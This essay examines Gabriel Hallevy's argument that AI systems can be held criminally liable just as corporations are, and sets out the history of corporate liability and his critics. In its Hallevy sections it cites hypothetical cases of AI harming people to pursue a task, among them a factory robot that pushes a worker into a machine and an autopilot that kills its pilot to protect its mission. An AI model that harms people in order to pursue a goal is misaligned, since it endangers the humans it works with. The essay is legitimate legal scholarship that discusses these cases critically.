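# Gabriel Hallevy's analogy between corporate criminal liability and AI criminal liability

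## How criminal law came to punish corporations

Corporate criminal liability allows courts to convict and punish a company itself, separately from the people who work for it. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, has used it since 2010 as a model for the criminal liability of AI systems. He argues that if courts can convict a company, which has neither soul nor body, they cannot consistently refuse to convict an AI system. His critics mainly answer that a company acts through human beings and an AI system does not. Both sides are arguing about law that English and American judges mostly made between 1635 and 1909, in cases about broken bridges, blocked roads and cheap freight for sugar.

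A crime usually has two parts. The external element (*actus reus*) is the conduct, circumstances and results that an offence requires. The fault element (*mens rea*) is the required mental state, such as intent, knowledge or negligence. In a bicycle theft, taking someone else's bicycle is part of the external element, and the dishonest intention to keep it is the fault element. Someone who takes the wrong bicycle by honest mistake has not stolen it. Some offences, many of them regulatory, have no fault element, and courts found these by far the easiest to apply to companies.

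A legal person is any entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, separates natural persons, who qualify by being human, from juridical persons, which hold whatever rights and duties a legal system gives them. Companies are the usual example of juridical persons, though India has recognised temples and New Zealand a river. A company can typically sue and be sued, make contracts, borrow, own property and be guilty of crimes. Criminal liability does not come automatically with the rest. English corporations owned property and went to court for centuries before judges accepted that they could commit crimes in general.

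### No soul and no body

The best-known statement of the old objection is a quip that later writers attribute to Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, that nobody should expect a corporation to have a conscience when it has "no soul to be damned ...". The exact words are uncertain. *Corporations — No Soul to Damn, No Body to Kick* (2022) cites an 1852 history of Europe for this version, published nearly half a century after Thurlow's death, and quotes another in which corporations "therefore do as they like". Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, mentions an ending, probably apocryphal, in which Thurlow adds in a stage whisper that a corporation ought to have both.

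The idea that a corporation has no soul is older than Thurlow. Coffee credits Pope Innocent IV with forbidding the excommunication of corporations in the thirteenth century because they had no soul to lose. In the *Case of Sutton's Hospital* (1612), which Brickey (1982) quotes in *Corporate Criminal Accountability*, an English court said that a corporation could not commit treason for the same reason.

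A corporation had no soul, and therefore no mind in which to form a wicked intention, so it could not be blamed. It also had no body with which to commit a crime. The lack of a body was an even greater obstacle to punishment, because the early felonies carried death or dismemberment. Trials were difficult too, because defendants had to appear in person at the assizes, the periodic criminal courts held around the country, and a corporation could appear only through an attorney.

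Courts eventually settled on fines, which only partly answer the objection. Coffee pointed out that to deter a calculating offender, a fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught must at least equal the expected gain. If a company worth $10 million could make $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of detection, the fine would have to be at least $12.5 million ($1 million divided by 0.08), which is more than the company has. When the offender is a person, a judge can make up the difference with prison time.

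### Bridges, roads and railways

The English rule against prosecuting corporations rested on little more than one remark. In 1701 Chief Justice Holt said that a corporation could not be indicted (formally charged with a crime) but that its individual members could. The report of the case contains only that remark, with no facts or context. Later judges cited it anyway, and William Blackstone included the same rule in his *Commentaries*, the standard account of English law.

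There was already an exception. In the *Case of Langforth Bridge* (1635), the Court of King's Bench enforced a duty to repair a public bridge. Brickey treats the decision as an early instance of corporate liability, though it is a weaker precedent than that suggests. The defendants were the inhabitants of a unit of local government, not a trading company, and a New Jersey court in *State v. Inhabitants of Hudson* later cited the case for the duty of a county's inhabitants to repair public bridges. The wrong was an omission, so nobody had to explain how a corporation could act. Brickey also notes that people at the time saw such prosecutions as a way to enforce a public duty, not as true criminal cases. The repair cases did establish that a corporation's duty continued when the people who ran it changed, as the court held in an 1811 case against the mayor of Stratford-upon-Avon.

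In *The Queen v. Birmingham and Gloucester Railway* (1842), a railway company had disobeyed a statute ordering it to build certain arches across its line. The court held that prosecutors could indict the company. They could avoid the rule on personal appearance by moving the case to the Queen's Bench, where an attorney could plead for the company. The offence was still a failure to act, like the unrepaired bridge, but the defendant was now a commercial enterprise.

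Four years later, in *The Queen v. Great North of England Railway* (1846), a company was prosecuted for an act. It had cut through a highway and left debris on it, which its statutory powers did not allow. Lord Denman, giving judgment, called it a "startling incongruity" to hold companies liable for omissions but not for acts. He reasoned that a company can be accused of putting a bar across a road as easily as of failing to mend the road, and can pay a fine for either. He also answered the suggestion that prosecutors should pursue the individuals instead. The public cannot know who voted for the order, he said, and the labourers who carried it out are too poor to make good the damage. He described the real offender as the corporation "acting by its majority", meaning a body of people taking decisions together.

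Denman then said that a company could not commit perjury or offences against the person, because these get their character from "the corrupted mind" of whoever commits them. So by 1846 English courts had held that a company could commit a criminal act. They did not have to decide whether it could have a guilty mind, because the offence before them, public nuisance, did not depend on wicked intention.

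American courts went through the same stages faster. New York's highest common-law court was already treating corporate liability for omissions as settled in 1834, in a case about the city of Albany and a river basin full of mud and dead animals. In *State v. Morris and Essex Railroad* (1852), the New Jersey court rejected the objection that a corporation has no body to act with, reasoning that a corporation with no hands of its own "may employ the hands of others". Two years later a Massachusetts court pointed out that the line between acts and omissions was often meaningless, since a company that builds a bad bridge has also failed to build a good one. Both courts still excluded crimes of evil intent from corporate liability. Over the next half-century other courts convicted companies of Sabbath-breaking, charging illegal interest and selling liquor to minors, and began to say that both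 the acts and the purposes of employees acting for a company belong to the company.

### The sugar rebates

The case that settled the question of corporate criminal liability in American federal law concerned freight rates for sugar. Railways had to publish their rates and keep to them, and the Elkins Act of 1903 punished companies for secretly refunding part of the charge. The New York Central's published rate from New York to Detroit was, for most of the period, 23 cents per hundred pounds. Its traffic managers agreed by letter that one Detroit dealer should in effect pay 18 cents, because the dealer might otherwise have shipped by water. The railway collected the full rate and then refunded the difference. A jury convicted the company and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, on six counts. The judge fined Pomeroy $1,000 per count and the company $18,000 per count, bringing the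 company's total to $108,000.

On appeal the company challenged the Act itself, which treated anything an employee did within the scope of the job as the carrier's own act. Its lawyers argued that the fine in effect punished innocent stockholders without a hearing. They also argued that the board had never authorised the rebates and could not lawfully have authorised a crime.

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), upheld the convictions. It started from civil law, where a company already had to pay for harm its employees did in the course of their work, even if they acted against express orders. Civil courts held the company liable because the employee was acting for its benefit, not because it had shared in the employee's malice. The Court said that it was going "only a step farther" in attaching a criminal penalty. Rebating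 was one of a large class of offences that consist in purposely doing what a statute forbids, and for those the Court saw no good reason not to attribute the knowledge and purposes of agents to their company.

The rest of the reasoning was practical. Laws against rebates had failed when only individuals could be punished, because the individuals acted on behalf of companies that took the profit. Corporations also handled nearly all interstate commerce, so exempting them from punishment would have removed the only effective means of control.

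The fault element in the case was the traffic managers' state of mind, which the Court attributed to the company on the ground that a corporation "can only act through its agents and officers". The opinion did not claim that the railway had a mind of its own. Nor did it directly explain why innocent stockholders should bear the loss, and doubts about whether corporate punishment is justified have persisted ever since. The Court also accepted that corporations cannot commit some crimes because of the nature of those crimes, but it did not name any.

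Companies have since been convicted of the kinds of offence that Denman thought no company could commit, including manslaughter. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), which opposes corporate criminal liability altogether, recounts how the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric pleaded guilty in June 2020 to 84 counts of manslaughter over a wildfire, under an agreement that limited the fine to $3.5 million.

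### One bribe under three rules

Legal systems that convict companies still differ on when a crime counts as the company's. Suppose a regional sales manager at a large construction firm pays a city official $50,000, and the firm gets a contract. Company policy forbids bribes, and nobody on the board knows about the payment.

An American federal court would apply respondeat superior, the rule that a company is liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs and for its benefit. Winning contracts was the manager's job and the firm stood to gain, so the firm would be guilty, and its written policy may well not protect it. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can also add together what different employees knew. If one clerk knew who had received the money and another knew that the recipient was a city official, the court can attribute both facts to the firm, even if no single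 person knew both.

The same firm would probably escape criminal liability under the traditional English rule, the identification doctrine, which counts the acts and mental states of a company's senior officers as the company's own. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes this as the general rule there in *Corporate criminal liability*. The test is whether the guilty person represents the company's "directing mind and will", a phrase quoted in Mondaq's *Corporate criminal liability*. A regional manager almost certainly doesn't meet that test, though a chief executive who paid the same bribe might well.

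This favours big companies. Taylor Wessing's *Law Commission paper on corporate criminal responsibility* (2023) points out that senior officers of a small firm are more likely to have full authority over the conduct in question than those of a large one, where authority is divided among more people. The Law Commission set out ten options for reform in 2022. Macfarlanes' *Corporate criminal liability* reports that the Commission rejected the American rule as a poor fit for the UK. Parliament then widened the English rule for economic crimes, including bribery, so that from late 2023 a senior manager's offence could also count as the company's. Our regional manager might or might not be senior enough.

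Organisational fault is the theory that a company is at fault because of how it is organised, whichever employee acted. A court applying it to the bribe would ask whether anyone checked large payments, whether staff had any training, and whether anyone could meet the sales targets honestly. Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery works roughly like this, since a company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures. Day's *The Law Commission and corporate crime* describes proposals to extend offences of this type to human rights violations in factories and supply chains. A country can also combine the approaches. Weigend's *Forms of Robot Liability* gives the example of Austria, where a company is liable if a manager commits the offence on its behalf, or if an ordinary employee does and management could, with due diligence, have prevented the offence or made it much harder.

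Respondeat superior and the identification doctrine both start from a human being's act, but differ over how senior that human being must be. Under organisational fault, the company's guilt depends on how people set up and supervised the firm, and the court need not find a particular employee at fault. The court still examines human conduct, but that of more people over a longer time.

### Germany

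Weigend describes corporate criminal liability as having spread from the United States to many other jurisdictions, with Europe more hesitant. In Germany, the important holdout, authorities can impose administrative fines on companies, sometimes very large ones, but these are not criminal convictions. The coalition government disagreed over a draft law on corporate sanctions with what Weigend calls semi-criminal features, and the parliamentary term ended in autumn 2021 without a vote on it. The critics of corporate criminal liability whom Weigend cites say that a corporation can neither act nor make moral judgments, which is essentially Thurlow's objection. An argument that starts from the fact that we already convict companies is much weaker in a German court.

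## Hallevy's argument from corporations to AI systems

Hallevy, who teaches at Ono Academic College, has compared AI systems with corporations in articles, two books and an email to a journalist. The rough summary of his argument below draws on all of these.

1. A defendant is criminally liable if it fulfils the external element and the fault element of an offence. The law asks for nothing else.
2. In particular, the defendant doesn't have to be morally responsible, meaning a fitting target of blame.
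3. Nor does it have to be human, because the law gave up that requirement when it began to convict corporations.
4. An AI system can fulfil both elements.
5. AI systems simulate human attributes better than corporations do.
6. It is therefore unreasonable to convict corporations and refuse to convict AI systems.

The first four premises would show only that a legal system can convict an AI system. New Zealand has made a river a legal person without committing itself to prosecuting it, and a parliament that could make AI systems criminally liable might sensibly decide not to. Consistency would require convicting AI systems only if there were also no relevant difference between them and companies. The fifth premise is the stronger claim that AI systems are better candidates for conviction than companies are. Hallevy tends not to separate these claims, although some are much better supported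 than others.

### Filling in the elements

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, asks whether the growing intelligence of AI entities subjects them to legal control "as any other legal entity". The word "other" presupposes that they already are legal entities. The article, which reappeared in Turkish as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018), opens with the death of a worker in a Japanese motorcycle factory in 1981. According to Hallevy, a robot wrongly identified the man as a threat to its task, calculated that the most efficient solution was to push him into a neighbouring machine, and went back to work. A factory robot of 1981 is unlikely to have made such a calculation.

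Hallevy's test for criminal liability requires both an act and a fault element, and he illustrates it with animals. A spider can move but cannot form a fault element, so its bite is not a crime. A parrot can repeat an insult without having the state of mind that defamation requires. Under this test, anything that meets both requirements is liable, whether it is a human, a corporation or an AI system.

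Hallevy considers the conduct requirement easy for an AI system to meet. If a robot swings its hydraulic arm into a bystander, he counts the movement as the external element of assault, and his later books accept any material performance as conduct. Omissions are even simpler, as they were for corporations, because the system need only have a duty to act and fail to act.

Hallevy concedes that the fault element is the real legal difficulty in most cases. He defines knowledge as "the sensory reception of factual data and the understanding of that data", as quoted in English by Ahern (2015) in *International criminal law and autonomous weapons*. In an AI system, cameras, microphones and touch sensors receive the data and a processor analyses it, which Hallevy considers not very different from how a brain processes input from the eyes and ears. His books give the example of a robot guard, which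 he considers aware because it takes in sights and sounds and uses them to determine whether it is facing an intruder.

In the 2010 article, Hallevy defines intent as having a goal that some event should happen. For murder, the goal is that a particular person should die, and a goal that someone has programmed into the system is sufficient. In his books, he adds that foresight can also establish intent. Criminal law can treat people as having intended a result if they foresaw that it was very probable and acted anyway, and a system that estimates probabilities can foresee results in this sense. Love, hatred and jealousy rarely matter because few offences require them. Hallevy accepts that an AI system cannot be guilty of the offences that do, such as some hate crimes.

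Defining knowledge as the reception and processing of data, and intent as having a goal, is a problem because a spider seems to meet both definitions. It senses vibrations in its web, its nervous system processes them, and it has the goal of catching whatever is there. Hallevy could answer that a spider doesn't understand what it senses, but then "understanding" must mean more than processing. He would have to show that machines understand in this stronger sense, and in the article he mostly just asserts that they do.

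Hallevy also considers defendants whom the law excuses, such as young children, who escape liability partly because they cannot grasp that what they do is wrong. He replies that most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden, but the only work he cites for this is a 2008 paper about a simulator for controlling a wheeled robot. Being able to steer around a forbidden area does not show that a system can know an act is wrong. Hallevy also suggests that the insanity defence might cover a malfunctioning algorithm and that a computer virus might count as intoxication.

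Hallevy extended the argument in *When Robots Kill* (2013). Charney, reviewing the book in *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, reads it as saying that almost any AI system can commit the external element of a crime, but only more advanced ones can have the awareness and volition that intentional crimes require. On this reading, even negligence and strict liability offences (those that need no proof of fault) require a system capable of awareness. Charney objects that Hallevy never clearly states the minimum capability required, calling the systems that qualify "strong AI" and leaving readers to work out what that means. Charney also objects that Hallevy writes as though existing machines already qualified, when they did not. The second objection weakens as the technology improves, but the first remains a problem because a court would need to know which systems it can try.

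### Is blame a condition?

Hallevy's comparison with corporations best supports his claim that defendants need not be morally responsible. In the summary of his book in HotAir's *When robots break the law*, corporations have no moral sentiments, thoughts or feelings, yet courts convict and punish them separately from any employees involved. If this accurately describes corporate criminal liability, a machine's lack of feeling does not rule out convicting it.

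Many defenders of corporate criminal liability would reject the description. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article in the New South Wales bar's journal, Bar News, reports the Australian Law Reform Commission's view that corporate criminal responsibility has a distinct purpose only if ideas such as retribution and denunciation can apply to a corporation. According to the article, the balance of opinion is that a corporation is itself a blameworthy moral agent. On that view, courts convict companies because companies can deserve blame, and Hallevy would have to show that AI systems can too. He can still point to the New York Central case, in which the Supreme Court did not discuss whether the company deserved blame. What courts have done therefore supports him, but the reasons many lawyers now give for it support him much less.

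### Three models of liability

Hallevy offers three models for deciding who is criminally liable for a crime that involves an AI system. Under the perpetration-via-another model, the system is an innocent agent, like a small child whom an adult sends to steal, and the programmer or user who exploited it is guilty. Under the natural-probable-consequence model, a programmer or user who did not intend the crime is liable because a reasonable person would have foreseen it. Under the direct liability model, the AI system itself is the offender.

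Hallevy's example of a foreseeable crime is a military autopilot programmed to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, the autopilot treats this as a threat to the mission and kills the pilot by cutting off the air supply or firing the ejector seat. If the programmer carelessly left out any limit protecting human life, the programmer is guilty of negligent killing, where the legal system has such an offence. Hallevy is harsher when the programmer planned a crime from the start. If a programmer builds a robot to rob a bank and it kills someone during the robbery, the programmer should be liable for the killing as if it had been committed knowingly.

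The corporate analogy supports direct liability, the only one of Hallevy's models in which something other than a human being is guilty. The other two models do not need the analogy, because courts have long punished people who act through innocent agents, and the rule about natural and probable consequences comes from the law on accomplices. Hallevy adds that the models can apply together, so convicting an autopilot would not clear its programmer of liability.

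### Sentencing a machine

A convicted AI system cannot go to prison in the ordinary way, and Hallevy points out that lawyers faced the same problem with companies. He proposes that a court ask what a penalty means for a human being, how it would affect an AI system, and which practical measure would be equivalent.

| Penalty | What it means for a person | Hallevy's equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
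| Death | Loss of life | Deleting the software that controls the system |
| Imprisonment | Loss of liberty | A fixed period out of use |
| Suspended sentence | The threat of prison after another offence | The same entry in the legal record |
| Community service | Compulsory work for the public | Compulsory work for the public |
| Fine | Loss of money or property | Payment if the system owns anything, otherwise labour |

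Hallevy also has a precedent in *United States v. Allegheny Bottling* (1988), in which a federal judge in Virginia sentenced a soft-drink bottler to three years' imprisonment for fixing prices. The judge reasoned that imprisonment essentially means restraint, and that a US marshal can restrain a company as well as a person. Hallevy reasons in almost exactly the same way. However, the judge then suspended the prison term, so the case is good evidence that a judge can hand down such a sentence but hardly any evidence about what carrying it out would achieve.

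Translating punishments to AI systems also creates a problem, because the loss can fall on the owner instead of the system. Suppose a court takes a hospital's surgical robot out of use for six months. The hospital has to cancel operations or rent another robot, while the robot loses nothing that it wanted. If the robot works off a fine, the owner loses the benefit of that labour. Punishing a company also harms innocent stockholders, but the company at least pays from its own account. Bar News makes a related point about deletion, that destroying a robot is unlikely to affect it as execution affects a person unless somebody has given it a will to live.

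Hallevy could reply that he isn't trying to make machines suffer. He defends deletion mainly because a deleted system cannot offend again, and HotAir reports that he thinks punishing AI systems can serve purposes including rehabilitation and incapacitation (making further offences impossible). But retraining or deleting a dangerous system doesn't require a trial. Its owner can do it, or a regulator can order it. The legal scholar Ying Hu has complained that Hallevy gives no reason to punish AI systems at all. That may be slightly unfair to the 2010 article, which offers a reason of sorts. Hallevy writes that people once feared corporations as they now fear AI, and that the fear receded once corporations became subject to criminal and company law. One of the works he cites for this history is Coffee's article, which raises doubts about whether fines deter companies.

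### From "no difference" to "much better"

The 2010 article returns to corporations at the end. Hallevy says lawyers held for centuries that a corporation could not commit a crime, until an English court dared to impose criminal liability on one in 1635. That decision, the *Langforth Bridge* case, was much less bold than he suggests. Lawyers then found ways for corporations to meet the requirements of criminal law despite having neither body nor soul, and he considers the result a success. He argues that AI systems, like corporations, play a growing part in human life and have no soul, and that some have no body. He concludes that there is "no substantive legal difference" between the criminal liability of corporations and that of AI systems.

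We might need a reason to think that the solutions used for corporations also fit AI systems. Both lack a soul, as do plenty of other things. This similarity removes one objection to convicting AI systems, but it doesn't make them like corporations in the ways that made corporate liability workable.

Hallevy makes the stronger claim in *When Robots Kill* (quoted in Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019, *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*). He writes that criminal law recognised decades ago that a corporation possesses life, freedom, body and property. It would be "unreasonable to decide otherwise" for AI systems, he argues, which "physically simulate these human attributes much better than do abstract corporations".

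The list is odd for this purpose, because life, freedom, body and property are things that a defendant can lose to a punishment or defend against an attacker, and none of them is part of the fault element. A robot certainly has a better claim to a body than a railway company, but a trading algorithm on a server does not. Companies are closer to humans on property, since they have assets and bank accounts and most AI systems have neither, as Hallevy had noted in 2010. The robot guard would have supported his claim better, because a machine that perceives, plans and acts on its own looks more like a human offender than a company does.

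Hallevy also extends the comparison to rights. In an email quoted by HotAir, he explains that corporations accept criminal liability as part of a "deal" that gives them certain basic rights, including the right to sue people, other corporations and even their own stockholders. He sees no significant difference if we think of AI entities in the same way. Taken literally, this would let a robot sue the factory that owns it. Hallevy's account gets the historical order wrong, since corporations had these rights centuries before they became criminally liable. A legislature could also make AI systems liable to punishment without giving them the right to sue anyone, though it would presumably have to let them defend themselves at trial.

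### The preface of 2015

Giannini's doctoral thesis, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sorts the scholars in this debate into expansionists, moderates and skeptics. Giannini puts Hallevy first among the expansionists and calls him the AI "Believer". Hallevy's second book on the subject, *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), extends the theory from physical robots that kill to all advanced AI systems and all offences. But he is more doubtful in the preface, where he writes that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines, at least for now. He argues that unless lawmakers change the basic definitions of criminal law, "this odd and weird consequence is inevitable".

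Someone who finds the conviction of a robot absurd can accept every step of Hallevy's reasoning and conclude that the law's definitions are wrong. A legislature could respond by defining knowledge to require consciousness, or by requiring the capacity to understand blame for any conviction. Read this way, the argument is mainly a useful challenge to those definitions. If the law's definition of knowledge covers a robot guard, lawyers ought to find out whether they meant it to. The comparison with corporations makes the challenge harder to answer, because anyone who changes the definitions to exclude machines has to explain why they should still cover companies.

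"Inevitable" is still too strong, because criminal statutes generally apply to persons. An AI system that fulfils every element of an offence cannot be a defendant until a legislature or a court treats it as a person. Corporations were treated as persons long before any were convicted. The premise that criminal liability requires only the two elements omits this step, and a legal system can refuse to treat AI systems as persons without redefining knowledge or intent.

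Hallevy doesn't seem to have changed his position since. In *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (2019), he presents the same three models as solutions within the current definitions of criminal law, and dates the major development in the punishment of non-human offenders to the seventeenth century. He republished the paper in 2024 as a chapter in a volume from a Lisbon conference. The chapter's reference list includes nothing later than his own 2015 books, so it omits the critics who have answered him since then. It also omits the studies of corporate punishment that he cited in 2010.

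## The objection that corporations act through people

A company can pay a bribe or block a road only if a person does it on the company's behalf, whereas an AI system, once started, can do a good deal without human help. Many of Hallevy's critics start from this difference. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) give the fullest version of the objection in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, though Hallevy is only one of their targets. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum had already compared AI systems with punishable corporations in 1992.

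Their subject is moral responsibility, which matters for Hallevy's reply. They conclude that almost nothing philosophers have said for or against blaming corporations helps us decide whether to blame an AI system.

### The people inside the company

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends blaming companies partly because of its effect on the people in them. Shareholders can carry on as before if we blame only the board, but blaming the company gives them a reason to put checks on the board and shows people in similar companies that they could be blamed too. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that this might work for companies, but an AI system has no people inside it to respond. Criticism may lead its maker to redesign it, but they see this as criticising how a device works rather than holding it responsible.

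Pettit also argues that blaming the company makes up a shortfall in blame when something bad has happened and no individual is at fault. Bhargava and Velasquez reject this even for corporations, because a bad outcome doesn't come with a fixed amount of blame that somebody has to receive. If they are right, a responsibility gap (a harm for which no human can be shown to be at fault) is not in itself a reason to blame an AI system.

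The usual arguments against blaming companies are about people too. A fine can hurt employees who had nothing to do with the crime, such as the cleaners, while the executives who committed it go free. Some critics also fear that we will start to put the company's good above that of its members. According to Bhargava and Velasquez, neither concern applies to AI systems, because nobody worries about sacrificing a computer chip to the interests of the whole machine.

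They go too far when they say that punishing an AI system could not hurt an innocent human. If a hospital loses its surgical robot, the hospital and its patients are worse off. They also say that humans do not operate AI agents "in any meaningful sense", but this is true of few systems in use. Somebody usually chooses the task, pays for the computing and can switch the system off. But these people are outside the system, and punishing it affects them only if they lose something they wanted.

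### The racist mortgage program

Bhargava and Velasquez illustrate the difference with a program that approves mortgages in a racist pattern because a racist programmer wrote it. If the programmer later gives up these racist beliefs, the program still turns down the same kinds of applicant. But if every member of a group gave up racist beliefs, Bhargava and Velasquez say, the group would stop behaving in a racist way, because its members would begin to remove any racist policies.

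They are right about the program but judge the group too hastily. A bank can keep a rule against small loans long after the people who wrote it have left, and the present staff may not know whom it excludes. If the bank uses the mortgage program, its lending also stays racist until somebody checks the results. But the bank has people who can find and change the rule, and the threat of a fine gives them a reason to look. The people who could retrain the program are outside it, so a penalty gives them the same reason only if they lose something by it.

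### To blame or not to blame

Bhargava and Velasquez then grant, for the sake of argument, that companies have beliefs, intentions and perhaps even feelings. They argue that we still could not blame a company for an oil spill, whether or not any of its members were to blame.

If some managers were to blame, the company has an excuse, because it could do only what its members made it do, and its intentions came from them. Bhargava and Velasquez compare the company to someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that they cannot help committing a crime.

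Suppose instead that nobody in the company was to blame. The company is capable of deserving blame, but nothing yet connects it to the spill. A visitor to an art museum is also capable of deserving blame, but that doesn't make the visitor guilty when somebody else sprays paint on a Mondrian. Even wanting the bad outcome isn't enough. In another of their examples, a mafia boss is planning to murder a rival when the boss's toddler, playing with what seems to be a toy gun, shoots the rival dead. The toddler is not to blame and the boss wanted the death, but the boss did not murder the rival. They think existing theories fail to explain how a company's intentions bring about what its members do, which we would need to know to blame the company.

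The comparison with the neuroscientist is the weaker half of the argument. The neuroscientist is an outsider who overrides an existing will. Managers who follow the company's procedures are not outsiders, because the company makes its decisions through them. Their part in those decisions no more excuses the company than a burglar's neurons excuse the burglar. The demand for a connection is harder to answer. Organisational fault might supply one if a firm's impossible targets and missing safety checks led its employees to cause the spill, but that might still not be enough for moral blame.

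Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that AI systems are blameless. It excuses companies because they act through other agents, and an AI system that acts by itself has no such excuse. It also isn't difficult to connect the act to the system, because the mortgage program itself rejected the applicants. Bhargava and Velasquez say that theories of AI responsibility escape this problem, so they think it may be easier to argue for AI responsibility directly than through corporations. This is close to Hallevy's claim that AI systems are better candidates for liability than companies.

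An AI system may have a different excuse, however, because a developer who sets a system's goals resembles the neuroscientist more than a manager who runs a company does. Bhargava and Velasquez reply in effect that a program no longer needs its programmer once it is running. But the neuroscientist's victim doesn't need the neuroscientist after the operation either, and we still excuse the victim.

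### The objection in law

Weigend makes a legal version of the objection, but first grants that the comparison has a point. If a manufacturer's cars have a fatal defect, something must have gone wrong in design, testing or production, but the police may never find out who was responsible, and the company is unlikely to help them. Harm by robots creates the same difficulty. Legal systems dealt with it by treating companies as offenders, although everyone knows that a company cannot physically act or form an intent. Weigend calls this a legal trick and asks why it should not work for robots too.

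The answer is that companies can do several things that robots cannot. They make free decisions through bodies, such as the board, that the law authorises to decide for them. The threat of punishment can deter them because it deters their managers. They can compensate victims and improve how they operate. Weigend accepts that people can improve a robot by retraining or supervising it, and that later generations of robots may be sensitive to moral blame. The conclusion is only that the corporate precedent is not enough to justify convicting today's robots.

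These differences are not equally serious. A legislature could solve the problem of compensation by requiring every AI system to have a fund behind it, though Chesterman notes that this would be much like compulsory insurance, with the system's legal personality a mere formality. He also warns that producers and users might use AI systems with legal personality to shield themselves from liability. This is the opposite of Pettit's fear, which was that people would escape blame by acting through companies if the companies themselves were not blamed.

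Deterrence is a harder problem. Chesterman notes that penalties for companies are aimed at human managers. A fine would influence an AI system only if its programming made it seek economic gain without regard for the criminal law. Developers could, in principle, build a system that counts expected fines as a cost, but they could usually program it to obey the law instead, which would make prosecuting it unnecessary.

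Chesterman also thinks it significant that the usual juridical persons, such as companies, religious bodies and governments, are all "aggregations of human actors". Exceptions such as New Zealand's river and Ecuador's ecosystem show that the law can grant personality to something with no human members. However, legal personality for nature has tended to bring rights without duties, and it mainly lets people go to court on nature's behalf. It is therefore a poor precedent for holding an AI system criminally liable.

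Giannini counts Dafni Lima among the skeptics about AI criminal liability. According to *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Canato, 2025), Lima observes that legal entities remain closely tied to the individuals who created them, whereas AI systems can increasingly operate without direct human intervention. Hallevy could accept this and argue that it helps his case, because a machine that acts alone is less like a company and more like a human offender. But to argue that AI systems deserve conviction even more than companies do, he would need all the differences between them to favour conviction, and the differences in deterrence and compensation do not.

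Peter Asaro, another skeptic, thinks the comparison has some value but needs much more work. He notes that Coffee's article on corporate punishment draws on Herbert Simon's research into how organisations make decisions. To punish a company effectively, we need to know who decides what at each level and change the incentives there. In passages that Giannini quotes, Asaro says that taking money from a company hurts it because it exists to make money, while a robot does not care about its physical state, so locking it up won't affect its decisions.

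Giannini is more willing to look for the people behind an AI system, and suggests that punishing the system could deter the humans who benefit from it, such as a company that uses one to make investments. Giannini also suggests that AI systems may only appear to lack an internal hierarchy. Many people develop an AI system, and their combined attitudes might create a temporary collective agent, rather like a criminal conspiracy. This brings the analogy closer, but it makes the group of developers the defendant instead of the machine they built.

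Giannini doesn't rely on the suggestion. The thesis concludes that the "real issue" is that AI systems cannot own funds and have no profit motive, so fining them would be useless. Lawmakers might still favour convicting the machine as an indirect way to penalise whoever profits from it, because prosecutors would have less need to prove which person or company caused the harm. But Giannini agrees with those who say other mechanisms would deter the people responsible just as well.

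### What Hallevy could reply

Hallevy doesn't seem to have answered Bhargava and Velasquez, but his premises support a reply. They discuss whether companies and machines deserve blame, while he discusses whether they can be liable under criminal law, which in his view does not require moral responsibility. The Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction without asking whether its traffic managers had left the railway any choice.

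Bhargava and Velasquez anticipated this reply. They write in a footnote that the legal question is "hardly worth investigating" because the law already holds non-human agents liable. They concede that the legal personhood of corporations might be a sufficient precedent for granting personhood to other non-humans. This gives Hallevy most of what he needs to show that the law *can* make an AI system a defendant, but it doesn't support his claim that refusing would be unreasonable. Bhargava and Velasquez add that the law can treat any kind of entity as if it were responsible, and that courts have in the past attributed crimes to pigs, rats and snails. Modern legal systems are not inconsistent when they decline to prosecute such animals.

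The footnote also gives a reason why morality matters in a legal argument. Velasquez argued in 2003 that the law on corporate liability derives at least partly from our ideas about moral responsibility. If those ideas are confused, the law based on them may be too.

Hallevy's reply deals with only part of the problem of attribution. The law has rules for connecting an employee's act to a company, so a court can do this without a philosophical theory. But all of those rules depend on what human beings did or failed to do. In the sugar rebates case, the Court could attribute the traffic managers' purposes to the railway, but there may be no human purpose to attribute to the mortgage program. Hallevy would have to show that the program has knowledge or intent of its own. The corporate cases never required a company to have either, so he has to rely on his own definitions of knowledge and intent.

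The reply is even weaker on deterrence. Hallevy might say that liability and the purpose of punishment are separate questions, since courts convict many thieves whom prison will not deter. That is fair for theft, which the law already punishes, but less persuasive when we are deciding whether to punish a new kind of defendant. The Supreme Court faced that question about corporations in 1909, and much of its reasoning was that punishing only individuals had failed to control the railways. Anyone who cites the decision as a precedent for punishing AI systems needs a comparable practical reason. Preventing further harm is a weak one because, as Chesterman also notes, the authorities can recall a product without making it a legal person.

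### Should we be punishing companies?

Hallevy's argument also assumes that convicting companies is a sound practice to extend to AI. The business ethicist John Hasnas, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote, has "no doubt" that fear of corporate punishment can make managers reduce wrongdoing. But he objects that this deterrence works by collective punishment, which is unjust to people who did nothing wrong.

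*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation*, which does not discuss AI, argues that companies cannot be proper defendants because they have no free will. Criminal law excuses people who act under duress because their will is not free. On this view, a company is never free, because it always acts on somebody else's will. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), managers had told a purchasing agent not to join a boycott of a supplier. The agent threatened the supplier anyway, out of personal annoyance with its representative, and the company was found guilty. Theories that give a company a mind of its own don't answer the objection, because its will still comes from its managers or employees.

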